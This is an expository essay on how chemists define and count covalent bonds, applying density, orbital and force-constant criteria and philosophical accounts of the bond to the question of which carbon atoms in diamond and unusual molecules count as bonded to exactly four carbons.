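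σ(1)σ(2) = [s_A(1)s_B(2) + s_B(1)s_A(2)] + [s_A(1)s_A(2) + s_B(1)s_B(2)]

The first bracket is the valence-bond function, and the second describes ions, with both electrons on the same atom. Because the brackets have equal weight, the simple molecular-orbital method predicts that a hydrogen molecule pulled apart will yield a pair of ions half the time, when it actually yields neutral atoms. The simple valence-bond function correctly predicts neutral atoms but leaves out the small ionic contribution at the molecule's normal bond length.

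*The Chemical Bond is a Real Pattern* (Seifert, 2022) describes how the valence-bond and molecular-orbital methods became associated with rival views of bonds. Walter Heitler and Fritz London published the valence-bond treatment of hydrogen in 1927, and Linus Pauling developed the method partly to preserve Lewis's bonds as real parts of molecules. Charles Coulson and Robert Mulliken took the success of molecular orbitals as a challenge to that picture, and Coulson called the bond "a figment of our own imagination". Kozuch notes that both methods converge on the same energy with enough refinement. They are different starting points for approximating the same wavefunction, so their success cannot show which picture of bonds is correct.

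### One wavefunction, many sets of orbitals

Even within the molecular-orbital method, the wavefunction doesn't determine the orbitals. Suppose that N electrons occupy N orbitals φ₁ to φ_N, counting the two spins separately. The simplest wavefunction that obeys the Pauli exclusion principle is a determinant:

Ψ = (1/√N!) det M, where Mᵢⱼ = φⱼ(xᵢ)

Row i of the matrix M corresponds to electron i, whose position and spin are xᵢ, and column j corresponds to orbital j. Swapping two electrons swaps two rows, which reverses the sign of the determinant, as the principle requires.

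Now replace the orbitals with mixtures of one another:

φ′ₖ = Σⱼ φⱼUⱼₖ

The matrix U must be unitary (U†U = 1), which ensures that the new orbitals are still normalized and independent of one another. The new matrix is M′ = MU. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

Ψ′ = (det U) Ψ

For a unitary matrix, det U is a number with absolute value 1. Multiplying a wavefunction by such a number does not change any probability, energy or density, so the two sets of orbitals describe the same state.

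Whether two helium atoms have a bonding pair of electrons depends on which orbitals are used to describe them. The electrons fill σ and σ*, so one can describe the atoms as having a bonding pair and an antibonding pair that cancel. Adding and subtracting σ and σ* gives one orbital centred on each atom. In that description there are only two unshared pairs, with no bonding to cancel.

Canonical orbitals have the advantage that each has a definite energy. Methane has four identical carbon–hydrogen bonds, but its four canonical valence orbitals have two different energies, one for a single orbital and another for the remaining three. When physicists use light to knock valence electrons out of methane, they do find two energies, at about 14 and 23 electronvolts. The experiment compares methane with the ion left behind, so it does not refute the four bonds. The four localized orbitals give the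 same wavefunction for methane itself as the canonical orbitals do, but they are a poor guide to what happens when it loses an electron.

### The four bonds of a diamond cell

Diamond's repeating unit, or cell, contains two carbon atoms, each with four valence electrons. Two electrons of opposite spin can share an orbital, so the eight valence electrons in each cell fill four orbitals. In a crystal of many cells, these orbitals form four bands, each a range of closely spaced energies.

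The canonical orbitals are Bloch functions, which extend through the whole crystal:

ψₙₖ(r) = e^(ik·r) uₙₖ(r)

Here n labels the band, the vector k determines how the function's phase changes from one cell to the next, and uₙₖ is the same in every cell. A crystal of N cells has N allowed values of k, so there are 4N filled Bloch functions, none of which belongs to a particular pair of atoms.

One can mix them into Wannier functions, which are concentrated in small regions:

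wₘ(r − R) = (1/√N) Σₖ e^(−ik·R) Σₙ ψₙₖ(r) Uₙₘ(k)

R is the position of a cell, and for each k, U(k) is a unitary matrix that mixes the four bands. The sum over k is also a unitary mixture, so the 4N localized Wannier functions describe the same state as the crystal-wide Bloch functions. Each cell has four Wannier functions and four bonds, two for each of its atoms. With a suitable choice of U(k), each Wannier function is centred on the middle of one carbon–carbon bond, which gives Lewis's picture of one electron pair per bond.

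This construction depends on diamond being an insulator, whose filled bands lie well below the empty ones in energy. In a metal, some bands are only partly filled, and it doesn't give such compact functions.

Other choices of orbitals are just as correct. One can assign to each cell the four bonds around one of its two atoms, A. Mixing the four bond functions can then give one rounded orbital and three two-lobed ones, all centred on A. Repeating this in every cell gives a description of diamond in which all the valence orbitals are centred on half of the carbon atoms.

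Physicists usually choose the mixture whose functions are the most compact. They minimize the total spread,

Ω = Σₘ (⟨r²⟩ₘ − |⟨r⟩ₘ|²)

where ⟨r⟩ₘ is the centre of function m and ⟨r²⟩ₘ is its average squared distance from the origin. With the origin at atom A, the sum of the ⟨r²⟩ terms is the same for both descriptions, because unitary mixing doesn't change it. The orbitals centred on A have ⟨r⟩ = 0. The bond functions have centres half a bond length away, so their total spread is smaller by 4 × (1.54/2)², or about 2.4 square ångströms per cell. The rule therefore prefers the bonds to the orbitals on A.

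Kozuch reports that some chemists think localization is circular because it assumes the bonds it is supposed to find. The compactness rule avoids this problem, since it is defined without reference to bonds or atoms. But there is no physical reason to prefer compact orbitals to any others. A program would also need a rule to match each orbital to a pair of atoms, though for diamond it could take the two nuclei nearest the orbital's centre.

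The charge of circularity is fairer against natural bond orbitals, because the method deliberately searches for a Lewis structure. Landis and Weinhold (2012), in *Densities, NBOs, and Lewis Structures*, explain that the program constructs orbitals for the atoms in the molecule, then looks for core, bond and unshared pairs that contain nearly two electrons each. For hydrogen fluoride, their example, it requires at least 1.90 electrons per pair. It finds one core pair, one bond and three unshared pairs, which together account for 99.95 percent of the electrons. The search guarantees a Lewis structure but not such a close fit, so the fit is evidence that the structure is really there.

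Localization methods can still give different orbitals. For a double bond between carbon and nitrogen in porphyrin, Kozuch finds that natural bond orbitals place one electron pair along the line between the atoms and one above and below it. A method that minimizes the orbitals' spread gives two identical curved "banana" bonds instead. Both methods place two pairs between the same two atoms, so the difference doesn't affect the diamond goal, which counts bonded neighbours.

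### Counting shared electrons without choosing orbitals

Some quantities avoid the choice of orbitals altogether. One is the delocalization index, which Matta and Boyd use to count the electron pairs shared between two of Bader's atoms. For a single determinant in which every filled orbital holds two electrons, it is

δ(A, B) = 4 Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ(A) Sⱼᵢ(B)

where Sᵢⱼ(A) is the overlap of orbitals i and j inside atom A. The formula contains orbitals, but mixing them changes S(A) to U†S(A)U and S(B) to U†S(B)U, and the sum stays the same because U and U† cancel. Bloch functions and Wannier functions must therefore give the same index for every pair of atoms in diamond.

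If a fraction p of an electron pair is on atom A and the rest is on atom B, the index is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 for an evenly shared pair and approaches 0 as the bond becomes ionic. For hydrogen fluoride, Landis and Weinhold put 77.7 percent of the bonding orbital on fluorine, which would make the index about 0.69. Their program treats a pair as ionic when more than 97.5 percent of it is on one atom, a limit set by convention that corresponds to an index of about 0.1.

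The index is above zero for atoms that chemists don't consider bonded, so it needs a threshold. *Non-covalent interactions from a Quantum Chemical Topology perspective* examines a related quantity, the exchange energy between two atoms, and concludes that covalency is a "sliding scale". Its data are more encouraging for the diamond goal than that phrase suggests. In ordinary molecules, the exchange energy is several hundred kilojoules per mole for directly bonded atoms, about 10 for atoms that share a bonded neighbour, and about a tenth of that for atoms one bond further apart. A plot of all 529 atom pairs in a small protein fragment recovers every bond in the Lewis structure. The unusually strong hydrogen bond between hydrogen fluoride and a fluoride ion falls in the gap between directly bonded atoms and the rest, at 183 when the calculation includes a further correction for how electrons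 avoid one another. But no hydrogen bond joins two carbon atoms, so a threshold anywhere in a wide range would probably give the usual list of carbon–carbon bonds.

An agent that stretches a bond will eventually cross any threshold. Bond order also falls gradually once the wavefunction is accurate enough to describe a broken bond. For H₂, this requires at least two determinants, one with both electrons in σ and one with both in σ*. If their probabilities are c₁² and c₂², the bond order is

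(2c₁² − 2c₂²) / 2 = c₁² − c₂²

At the normal bond length, c₂² is small and the bond order is slightly below 1. As the atoms separate, both probabilities approach one half and the bond order falls smoothly to 0. Stretching one carbon–carbon bond has much the same effect, so counting whole bonds requires a cut-off somewhere on the curve.

Fractional bond orders also occur in unstretched molecules. In the simple account, each carbon–carbon bond in benzene's six-atom ring has an order of 1½, because the second electron pairs of three double bonds are spread evenly over all six bonds. In graphite the order is 1⅓. Each graphite atom has three such bonds, so their orders add up to 4, the same total as for a diamond atom with four bonds of order 1. An agent that added up bond orders instead of counting bonded neighbours would mistake graphite for diamond.

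In a recent paper, *Chemical Bonds in Molecules Are Covalent but Not Ionic*, Li, Ding and colleagues propose unifying the categories of covalent and ionic bonds. They analyse bonds from H₂ and Li₂ to the fluorides and chlorides of sodium and heavier alkali metals. They find that the bonding in all the neutral molecules comes from constructive interference between the wavefunctions of neutral fragments, and conclude that these bonds are covalent, with different degrees of polarity. On this account NaF has a covalent bond, although its atoms share almost no electron density. Anyone who adopted the account would need another way to say what "covalent" excludes. To apply it to diamond, they would again have to decide how to divide the crystal into fragments.

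## The definitions applied to carbon bound to four carbons

In ordinary diamond, the methods based on electron density and on orbitals give the same count of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbons. The result of the force test doesn't match that count, and for a few unusual molecules the other methods also disagree with each other.

### Diamond

Beyer, Grønbech and colleagues (2023), in *Electron density and thermal motion of diamond at elevated temperatures*, measured powdered diamond with X-rays between 100 and 1,000 K. The crystal's repeating cube has sides of 3.567 ångströms, which puts neighbouring atoms 1.545 ångströms apart. All the bonds are equivalent, so there is only one kind of bond critical point. The electron density at that point is 1.61 to 1.64 electrons per cubic ångström, or about 0.24 per cubic bohr, which is above the 0.20 that Matta and Boyd give for covalent bonds.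 The sum of the density's three curvatures (the Laplacian) is strongly negative there, another sign of covalent bonding.

These values barely change with temperature once the analysis separates the atoms' vibration from the density. An agent that applied the density criterion to the atoms' average positions would therefore get the same answer for hot and cold diamond.

The measured density also gives a rough bond order. Matta and Boyd's formula for the carbon–carbon bonds of estrone converts the density to about 0.94 shared electron pairs, close to the one pair in Lewis's model.

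Orbital methods find the same bonds. One of them adds up the energy from interactions between orbitals on two neighbouring atoms. *From Mono- to Hexa-Interstitials* (2025) reports −11.4 electronvolts per bond in perfect diamond with one standard approximation and −9.64 with another. Müller, Reitz and colleagues (2025), in *Orbital-based bonding analysis in solids*, prefer such methods to density-based ones because the density doesn't include the wavefunction's phase, which determines whether orbitals reinforce or cancel each other. That is an advantage in general, but it doesn't change which bonds are found in diamond.

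### Why the force test gives diamond a score of zero

Kozuch's objection to the literal force test applies to crystals as well as molecules, since any two atoms in a crystal resist separation. Under that test, each atom in a one-carat diamond is bonded to about 10²² others instead of four, so none of them counts as carbon bound to exactly four carbons.

Small molecules score better. In an isolated molecule with five carbon atoms, the test treats each carbon as bonded to the other four, so all five count. A molecule of pentane, an ingredient of petrol, would score five.

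Adding a threshold helps, but 100 newtons per metre, the usual upper limit for non-covalent attractions, is too low. In Beyer and colleagues' data, the mean squared displacement of an atom in any one direction at 1,000 K is 0.0037 square ångströms. An atom on a spring of stiffness κ has a mean squared displacement of about kT/κ, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This gives a stiffness of about 380 newtons per metre, or roughly 400 after a correction for quantum motion. When two distant atoms are pulled apart, each gives way separately, like two springs joined end to end, so the force constant for the pair is half as large. It is therefore about 200 newtons per metre, above the threshold, however far apart the atoms are.

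A threshold of 100 would therefore leave diamond's score at zero. The threshold would have to be well above 200 but below the 400 or so of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond.

### Four carbon neighbours without diamond

A neopentane molecule scores one, for its central carbon atom, by every method except the literal force test. Seventy-two grams of neopentane therefore score as much as twelve grams of diamond, although neopentane is a gas at room temperature. The definition includes neopentane because it considers only each atom's immediate neighbours, not whether they belong to a crystal. Requiring each of the four neighbours to have four carbon neighbours as well would exclude neopentane, but it would also exclude the atoms just beneath a diamond's surface.

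Hexagonal diamond, or lonsdaleite, is closer in structure to ordinary diamond. Each atom has four neighbours at nearly the same distances as in diamond, but the layers repeat every two instead of every three. Theorists also predict a denser form of carbon called BC8, which should become the most stable form at about ten million times atmospheric pressure. Each of its atoms has four nearest neighbours in a distorted tetrahedron. Yudkowsky's definition counts every interior atom of both materials. A jeweller or a mineralogist might object, but they would be disputing the meaning of the word "diamond", which no theory of bonding could settle.

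### [1.1.1]Propellane

In [1.1.1]propellane, C₅H₆, the dispute is about whether two of the carbon atoms are bonded to each other. These atoms, the bridgeheads, sit at opposite ends of a small cage. Each is bonded to the same three CH₂ carbons, which connect the bridgeheads like the blades of a propeller. If the bridgeheads are also bonded to each other, both have four carbon neighbours and the molecule scores two; otherwise it scores zero.

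The short distance between the two bridgehead carbons in [1.1.1]propellane suggests a bond, but the cage would hold them close together even without one. *Rationalizing the diverse reactivity of [1.1.1]propellane through σ–π-delocalization* (Sterling, Dürr and colleagues, 2020) cites a measured distance of 1.594 ångströms, only slightly longer than a bond in diamond. In bicyclo[1.1.1]pentane, which has the same cage with a hydrogen atom on each bridgehead, the two carbons are about 1.88 ångströms apart, and chemists draw no bond between them.

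The best energetic evidence comes from comparing these two molecules. Removing the two bridgehead hydrogens from bicyclopentane turns it into propellane. According to Wu, Gu and colleagues (2009), in *The Inverted Bond in [1.1.1]Propellane is a Charge-Shift Bond*, this takes only 143 kilocalories per mole, whereas breaking two separate carbon–hydrogen bonds would take about 200. If a new bond between the bridgeheads accounts for the difference, its strength is 59 to 65 kilocalories per mole. *The “Inverted Bonds” Revisited* (Laplaza, Contreras-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) discusses another explanation, that the two carbon–hydrogen bonds in bicyclopentane may repel each other strongly, so that removing the hydrogens takes less energy even without a new bond.

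Wu and colleagues used valence-bond calculations to isolate the central pair of electrons. They compared the real molecule with a hypothetical state in which that pair produces no bonding, and did the same for ethane, which has an ordinary carbon–carbon bond.

| Result (energies in kilocalories per mole) | Ethane | Propellane |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lowering from the central electron pair | 138.5 | 119.1 |
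| Part due to mixing covalent and ionic structures | 36.3 | 72.2 |
| Weight of the covalent structure | 55% | 62% |

The central bond looks almost as strong as ethane's, but more than half of its strength comes from mixing the covalent structure with ionic ones, in which both electrons are on the same atom. Wu and colleagues call this a charge-shift bond and say that it is neither classically covalent nor classically ionic. Shaik, Chen and colleagues later sorted 16 carbon–carbon bonds into a covalent family and a charge-shift family in *An excursion from normal to Inverted C-C bonds shows a clear demarcation*. So even someone who accepts that the bond exists could give propellane a score of zero, because the goal specifies covalent bonds.

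The density evidence is mixed. In a compound derived from propellane, X-ray measurements give 1.31 electrons per cubic ångström at the central critical point, compared with 1.55 for the bonds to the CH₂ groups. The central value is equivalent to 0.194 electrons per cubic bohr, just below Matta and Boyd's 0.20. The Laplacian there is positive, whereas in diamond it is negative. But Rzepa (2010), in *The weirdest bond of all?*, finds that the Laplacian is strongly negative along three curved paths around the sides of the cage. The bond therefore looks like a charge-shift bond along the straight line between the bridgeheads, but may be covalent along the curved paths.

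Orbital methods also give conflicting results. Sterling and colleagues calculate that 1.91 electrons occupy the central bonding orbital and 0.09 the antibonding one, giving a bond order of 0.91. Laplaza and colleagues instead ask whether each orbital pulls the bridgeheads together or pushes them apart. They find that the orbitals along the central line are slightly repulsive overall, and that the bonding, about 50 kilocalories per mole, comes from orbitals that pass through the CH₂ groups. To test the direct bond in isolation, they also bent the hydrogens of ethane towards its centre, imitating the shape of propellane's bridgeheads. The bond energy fell from 114 kilocalories per mole to under 6 at an angle of 70 degrees. At 60 degrees, roughly the angle in propellane, the two halves no longer held together.

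The same method gives 15 to 20 kilocalories per mole of bonding between the bridgeheads of bicyclopentane. If any net bonding counts as a bond, that molecule also scores two.

There is little doubt that something holds the bridgeheads together, but the evidence that the bonding belongs to that particular pair of atoms is weaker. Karadakov, Stewart and Cooper (2023), in *Magnetic Shielding Analysis of Bonding in [1.1.1]Propellane*, mapped how the electrons would shield a magnetic probe at points in and around the cage. They conclude that the bonding involves all five carbon atoms and doesn't divide straightforwardly into separate bonds. They also describe the charge-shift account as the prevalent view, though chemists still dispute it. If Karadakov and colleagues are right, a list of bonded pairs, which the diamond goal requires, is the wrong kind of description for this molecule.

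### Very long bonds and a bond with one electron

Chemists draw a bond between some carbon atoms that are unusually far apart. *Direct evidence for a carbon–carbon one-electron σ-bond* (Shimajiri, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a molecule in which bulky groups force two carbon atoms 1.806 ångströms apart at 400 K. When chemists first reported this bond in 2018, it was the longest carbon–carbon single bond known in a neutral hydrocarbon. Each of the two atoms has three other carbon neighbours, so if they are bonded to each other, both are bound to four carbons and the molecule scores two.

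Few chemists would deny that the two atoms are bonded, since they share an electron pair. But the calculated force constant is only 113.7 newtons per metre, compared with 445.9 for ethane. It is even well below the value of about 200 for distant atoms in diamond, a large gap even though the two figures come from different methods. Any force-constant threshold low enough to count this bond would also count those distant atoms as bonded, so diamond would not get its usual score.

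Shimajiri and colleagues then used iodine to remove one electron from the molecule. The two carbon atoms moved to 2.921 ångströms apart, almost twice the normal bond length but less than the 3.4 ångströms at which unbonded carbon atoms usually touch. The X-ray data show some electron density between them, and light scattered by the crystal shows a stretching vibration at a lower frequency than in the original molecule. The calculated force constant is 56.8 newtons per metre. They conclude that a single shared electron bonds the two atoms, a possibility Linus Pauling proposed in 1931.

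Rzepa disagrees in a blog post, *A carbon-carbon one-electron bond! Or a weak carbon-carbon interaction?* (2024). Rzepa thinks the link between the two carbons is probably an "interaction" and not a bond, but expects people to call it a bond anyway. Much of the electron is spread over the surrounding rings, the Laplacian between the two carbons is positive, and removing the electron lengthens the gap by only 0.11 ångström. By one analysis, some hydrogen-carbon contacts elsewhere in the molecule are stronger. Both sides largely agree about where the electron is but differ over how little sharing is enough for a bond. Shimajiri and colleagues estimate that the two carbons share 0.76 of an electron, or 0.38 of a pair.

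Some bond orders would not help here because they don't always fall as atoms move apart. Manz (2017) points out that for two hydrogen nuclei sharing one electron equally, several standard bond orders equal one half at any distance, even infinite. Manz also tested 13 bond orders on stretched oxygen molecules. Ten failed at least one consistency test, and the other three came from Manz's own method of dividing the electron density among atoms.

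### A carbon atom with six neighbours

Removing two electrons from hexamethylbenzene, a six-carbon ring with a methyl (CH₃) group on each carbon, turns the ring into a pyramid. Five of the ring's carbons form the base and the sixth sits at the top, about 1.7 ångströms from each of them. The top carbon has six carbon neighbours, the five in the base and the one in its methyl group.

In the simple account, three electron pairs hold the top carbon to the five base carbons, so each contact has about 0.6 of a pair. If all five contacts count as bonds, the top carbon has too many neighbours to score, but each base carbon has exactly four: two other base carbons, its own methyl group and the top carbon. The molecule therefore scores five. If none of the contacts counts, it scores zero.

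The wording "exactly four" matters because "at least four" would add the top carbon to the score. Under the literal force test, diamond would also count with "at least four", since every atom would have more than four neighbours, but so would graphite.

### The counts compared

The table gives the score for each case. The force test assumes isolated molecules. The last column requires at least half a shared electron pair, a cut-off chosen for illustration.

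| Case | Force test without a threshold | Bond path | Density of at least 0.20 per cubic bohr | At least half a shared pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond or hexagonal diamond, per interior atom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neopentane | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [1.1.1]Propellane | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Molecule with the 1.806 Å bond | 0 | 2 | Probably 0 | 2 |
| The same molecule without one electron | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
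| Hexamethylbenzene without two electrons | 0 | 5 or 0 | Probably 0 | 5 |

All the methods except the force test agree on the first two rows, where the only question is whether to call the material diamond. In the other rows, they disagree about which atoms are bonded. "Exactly four" is a problem only when a method gives more than four neighbours, as the force test does in diamond and a lenient criterion does at the top of the pyramid.

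### How much of an ordinary diamond is in dispute

None of the disputed molecules occurs inside a diamond, but a real diamond has surfaces and defects. If a one-carat stone were a cube, about one in seven million of its atoms would be on the surface. In the powder that Beyer and colleagues used, with grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across, roughly one atom in two thousand would be. Surface atoms generally have at most three carbon neighbours by any reasonable criterion, so they lower the score without making it ambiguous.

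Nitrogen, the most common impurity in diamond, has a similar effect. Each nitrogen atom replaces a carbon neighbour of up to four carbon atoms. In a diamond with one nitrogen atom per thousand, this excludes at most four carbon atoms in a thousand, and all the criteria exclude the same ones.

Extra carbon atoms wedged into the crystal distort the bonds around them. *From Mono- to Hexa-Interstitials* finds bond lengths from 1.40 to over 1.60 ångströms near clusters of these atoms, mostly within the range of familiar carbon–carbon bonds. It also finds that uneven charges make some bonds slightly polar, which would matter only under a very strict definition of "covalent".

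The definitions are more likely to give different results around a missing atom, or vacancy. The four carbon atoms around a vacancy are about 2.5 ångströms apart and have three neighbours each, and their four leftover electrons are spread over all of them. Under a lenient criterion, some of these atoms might count as weakly bonded across the gap, which would give them a fourth neighbour. But an untreated gem usually has less than one vacancy per million atoms, so the choice of criterion would change its score by at most a few parts per million.

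## What philosophers of chemistry say a bond is

Most of the criteria give the same answer for ordinary diamond, perhaps because they all detect the same thing. If so, the diamond goal could refer to that thing, and the disagreement over propellane would only show that some criteria detect it badly. But some philosophers of chemistry deny that bonds exist, while others identify a bond with a part of a molecule, a fact about the whole molecule's energy, or a pattern in how its particles interact.

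### Coulson's denial

Lewis wrote in 1923 that organic chemists think of the bond as "a definite physical reality". Charles Coulson, one of the founders of quantum chemistry, wrote in 1955 that it does not exist and that "no-one has ever seen it, no-one ever can". That is a weak reason to deny that bonds exist, because nobody has seen an electron either, and Coulson's theory was about electrons. The success of the molecular-orbital method was a better reason, but Scerri points out that Slater and John Van Vleck showed in the 1930s that this method is mathematically equivalent to the valence-bond method, which describes molecules in terms of bonds.

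Coulson's denial was also narrower than it sounds. He was rejecting a separate object that ties atoms together, but Seifert quotes another line from the same article in which Coulson suggests that describing a bond essentially means describing "the pattern of the charge-cloud".

### Parts of a molecule, or facts about its energy

Hendry named the structural and energetic conceptions of the bond in his 2008 article *Two Conceptions of the Chemical Bond*. On the structural conception, bonds are "material parts of the molecule" that account for localized relationships between particular atoms. The conception identifies a bond by its role in chemical explanations and leaves physicists to find out what plays that role. Nineteenth-century chemists could therefore have been referring to bonds before anyone had discovered the electron. According to Seifert, the structural conception doesn't always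 require a bond to involve exactly two atoms.

On the energetic conception, talk of bonding is talk of "facts about energy changes between molecular or supermolecular states". On this view, nuclei and electrons form a stable whole that need not have bonds as parts. Hendry describes this as more a theory of bonding than a theory of bonds.

The energetic facts don't contain the number four. Graphite is slightly more stable than diamond, but it scores nothing.

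Hendry argues that the energetic conception is incomplete, citing a molecule described by the chemist Jerome Berson. The molecule is a five-membered carbon ring with two unpaired electrons whose spins are parallel. It has fewer bonds than a related molecule in which those electrons pair up, yet it is more stable. Scerri replies that it is a mistake to count one bond per electron pair, and that the more stable molecule has more bonding. He adds that its ring is under less strain, and that the same arrangement with opposite spins is less stable than the molecules with more bonds. On either view, a molecule's total energy also reflects strain and spin, so one cannot infer a list of bonds from it.

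### Weisberg's robustness argument

Weisberg (2008), in *Challenges to the Structural Conception of Bonding*, asks whether quantum models still contain localized bonds as they improve. He uses a form of robustness analysis, which looks for features that several conflicting models share, since these are less likely to result from any one model's simplifications. He also compares each model with experiment. On his reading of the structural conception, a covalent bond is a directional region of electron density that lies between individual atoms and holds them together.

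His examples are models of the hydrogen molecule. The crudest assigns electron 1 to nucleus A and electron 2 to nucleus B. Heitler and London allowed the electrons to change places. A further improvement adds ionic terms, in which both electrons are on the same atom, with an adjustable weight λ:

s_A(1)s_B(2) + s_B(1)s_A(2) + λ[s_A(1)s_A(2) + s_B(1)s_B(2)]

The Heitler–London function has λ = 0, and the simple molecular-orbital function has λ = 1.

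| Model of H₂ | Energy to separate the atoms (kJ/mol) | Bond length (picometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Each electron assigned to one nucleus | 24 | 90 |
| Heitler–London | 303 | 86.9 |
| Simple molecular orbital | 260 | 85 |
| Valence bond with adjustable ionic terms | 388 | 74.9 |
| Experiment | 458 | 74.1 |

In 1968 Kolos and Wolniewicz used a function with 100 terms and came within 0.01 kilojoules per mole of experiment. Modern molecular-orbital calculations let electrons avoid each other by adding states in which they occupy higher-energy orbitals. For example, when one electron is between the nuclei, the other can be on the far side of the molecule.

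Weisberg finds that two features persist as models of the bond improve. Forming the bond lowers the energy, and models agree better with experiment when they allow the electrons to spread out more. Localization does not persist, because the improvements make the bond less directional and less confined to the space between the atoms. He concludes that no straightforward version of the structural conception can be right, although a revised one might be. On an undated research page, he goes further, writing that the structural conception "does not refer". He would treat the bond as an idealized model extremely useful to chemists.

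The calculated energy doesn't improve steadily as delocalization increases. The simple molecular-orbital function has a large ionic part and the Heitler–London function has none, yet the molecular-orbital energy is further from experiment. The best value of λ lies between the two. Most of the improvement from 303 to 388 comes from letting the orbitals shrink, which moves electrons closer to the nuclei. The calculation that gives 388 includes this change, which alone raises the Heitler–London figure to about 365.

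### The replies by Hettema and Scerri

Hinne Hettema, in a note written in response, doubts that the covalent bond is in trouble. Hettema observes that Weisberg omits a small modification of the Heitler–London function, named after Coulson and Inga Fischer. It gives each electron in the pair a slightly distorted orbital, s_A + μs_B or s_B + μs_A, where μ is a small number. Pairing these as Heitler and London did, and multiplying out, gives

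(1 + μ²)[s_A(1)s_B(2) + s_B(1)s_A(2)] + 2μ[s_A(1)s_A(2) + s_B(1)s_B(2)]

Apart from a constant factor, this equals the function with ionic terms when λ = 2μ/(1 + μ²). If λ is 0.25, μ is about 0.13. One can therefore describe the same wavefunction as a mixture of covalent and ionic structures, or as one covalent pair in which each orbital extends slightly towards the other atom. The second description keeps much of the localized bond, so adding ionic terms is not in itself evidence against the structural conception.

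Scerri (2022), in *A commentary on Weisberg’s critique of the ‘structural conception’ of chemical bonding*, objects that Weisberg mistakes mathematical flexibility for physical spreading. A function with more adjustable terms can fit better regardless of what those terms represent. The term in Heitler and London's function that swaps the two electrons reflects the fact that electrons are indistinguishable, which doesn't imply that they move more freely. Scerri regards the ionic terms as a form of localization, since they put both electrons on one atom. He also argues that electrons' tendency to avoid each other counteracts delocalization and cannot be characteristic of bonding, since it occurs in single atoms too. These objections are persuasive because they show that Weisberg uses "delocalization" for several different effects.

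Some of Scerri's other objections are weaker. He complains that Weisberg ignores the antibonding orbital, but that orbital is empty in the simple model of hydrogen's ground state. He also cites diamond as a counterexample to the idea that covalent bonds are directional, because its bonding is "multi-directional just as in classic cases of ionic bonding". Here he overlooks Lewis's 1913 argument, recounted by Hendry, that each ion in potassium chloride attracts all its oppositely charged neighbours equally and has no special relationship with any one of them. Such a crystal has a geometrical structure, but if Lewis was right it has no bond structure. A carbon atom in diamond does have a special relationship with four neighbours, because the electron density is concentrated along the lines joining it to them.

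Scerri is right that hydrogen is a poor test of direction, since two atoms always lie on a straight line. He and Hettema refer instead to Pauling's hybrid orbitals. These combine carbon's outer s orbital, which is spherical, with its three p orbitals, which point along perpendicular axes. Two of the four combinations are

h₁ = ½(s + pₓ + p_y + p_z) and h₂ = ½(s + pₓ − p_y − p_z)

The two orbitals point in the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so the angle is 109.5 degrees, the same as between neighbouring bonds in diamond. A chemist could choose other orbitals, but these show that a quantum description can include direction. Diamond would have been a fairer test of the structural conception than H₂.

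Scerri concludes more broadly that the two conceptions mark no real difference in what exists. In the 2022 article he treats them as the outlooks of a working chemist and a working physicist, and considers neither more correct unless one assumes that physics is always the final authority. In his later commentary on Hendry, he calls the debate "vacuous", although he thinks that the energetic view prevails if one has to choose. He endorses a remark by the philosopher Paul Needham that molecules, atoms and electrons exist, "whereas bonding is something they do".

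This may be right about whether bonds exist, but it still leaves a problem for the diamond goal. Two chemists could agree about every electron in a molecule, while one talks of bonds and the other only of stabilization. Only the first could say how many carbon atoms a given atom is bonded to. Needham's remark doesn't rule out counting bonds, since handshakes are also something people do, and we can count them. But a handshake has two definite participants, and the bonding in propellane may be shared among five carbon atoms rather than divided into pairs.

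### Bonds as real patterns

Seifert proposes that bonds are real patterns of interactions between subatomic particles, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion for real patterns. In 1991 Dennett considered pictures made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. One can always describe such a picture by listing the colour of each of the 900 dots, which Dennett calls the bit map. If the dots form five black boxes, one can instead give the boxes' number, size and position. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. An efficient description may leave out some stray dots, which count as noise.

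Seifert takes a molecule's bit map to be the quantum state found by solving the full equation without approximations. Methane, CH₄, has five nuclei and ten electrons, so its wavefunction depends on 45 coordinates and its particles interact in 105 pairs. A chemist can describe the molecule as a carbon atom with four covalent bonds to hydrogen atoms, ignoring carbon's two inner electrons.

Dennett measures a description's efficiency by its length in bits. Seifert doesn't think this makes sense for molecules and, following the philosopher Jessica Wilson, instead counts degrees of freedom, the independent parameters needed to specify the parts of a system's state that affect its behavior. One description is more efficient than another if it restricts, reduces or eliminates some of these degrees of freedom. Seifert wants a measure that depends on the molecule, not on what scientists find simple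 or can currently compute.

Seifert's main example of efficiency is the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. Treating methane's nuclei as fixed reduces the number of coordinates from 45 to the electrons' 30. (She describes this as ignoring the interactions between nuclei, but the approximation keeps their repulsion.) However, chemists make this approximation before identifying any bonds, and it simplifies the calculation of every later quantity, including the electron density between two of methane's hydrogen atoms, which chemists don't regard as bonded. Efficiency in this sense therefore cannot explain why some interactions are bonds and others are not.

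Seifert discusses the objection that too many patterns count as real. Density calculations for methane show a pattern between the hydrogen atoms as well as between carbon and hydrogen, and what counts as a pattern under one method may count as noise under another. Some critics of Dennett infer that none of the patterns is real. Others accept them all, which would leave bonds with no special status.

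She takes her answer from James Ladyman and Don Ross, who count a pattern as real only if it is indispensable to generalizations that predict and explain what happens. Carbon–hydrogen bonds largely determine methane's shape and reactions, while the interactions between its hydrogen atoms contribute little. Chemists don't usually count attractions between neighbouring molecules as bonds, but they do count hydrogen bonds, which explain why water has such a high boiling point. The philosopher Majid Beni objects that usefulness depends on the investigator's interests. Seifert replies that experiments determine whether a generalization succeeds, whatever the investigator hoped to find.

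### Whether usefulness selects one criterion

This answer excludes the hydrogen pairs in methane, but it doesn't single out one bond criterion, because several support successful generalizations. Electron density at the bond critical point predicts the number of shared pairs in ordinary carbon compounds, and force constants predict how fast bonds vibrate. Seifert accepts this consequence, writing that "all scientifically admissible methods and classifications of bonds identify real patterns". That supports her aim of defending the reality of bonds. For propellane, however, the bond-path criterion gives a diamond score of two and the density threshold gives zero, and her account provides no reason to reject either.

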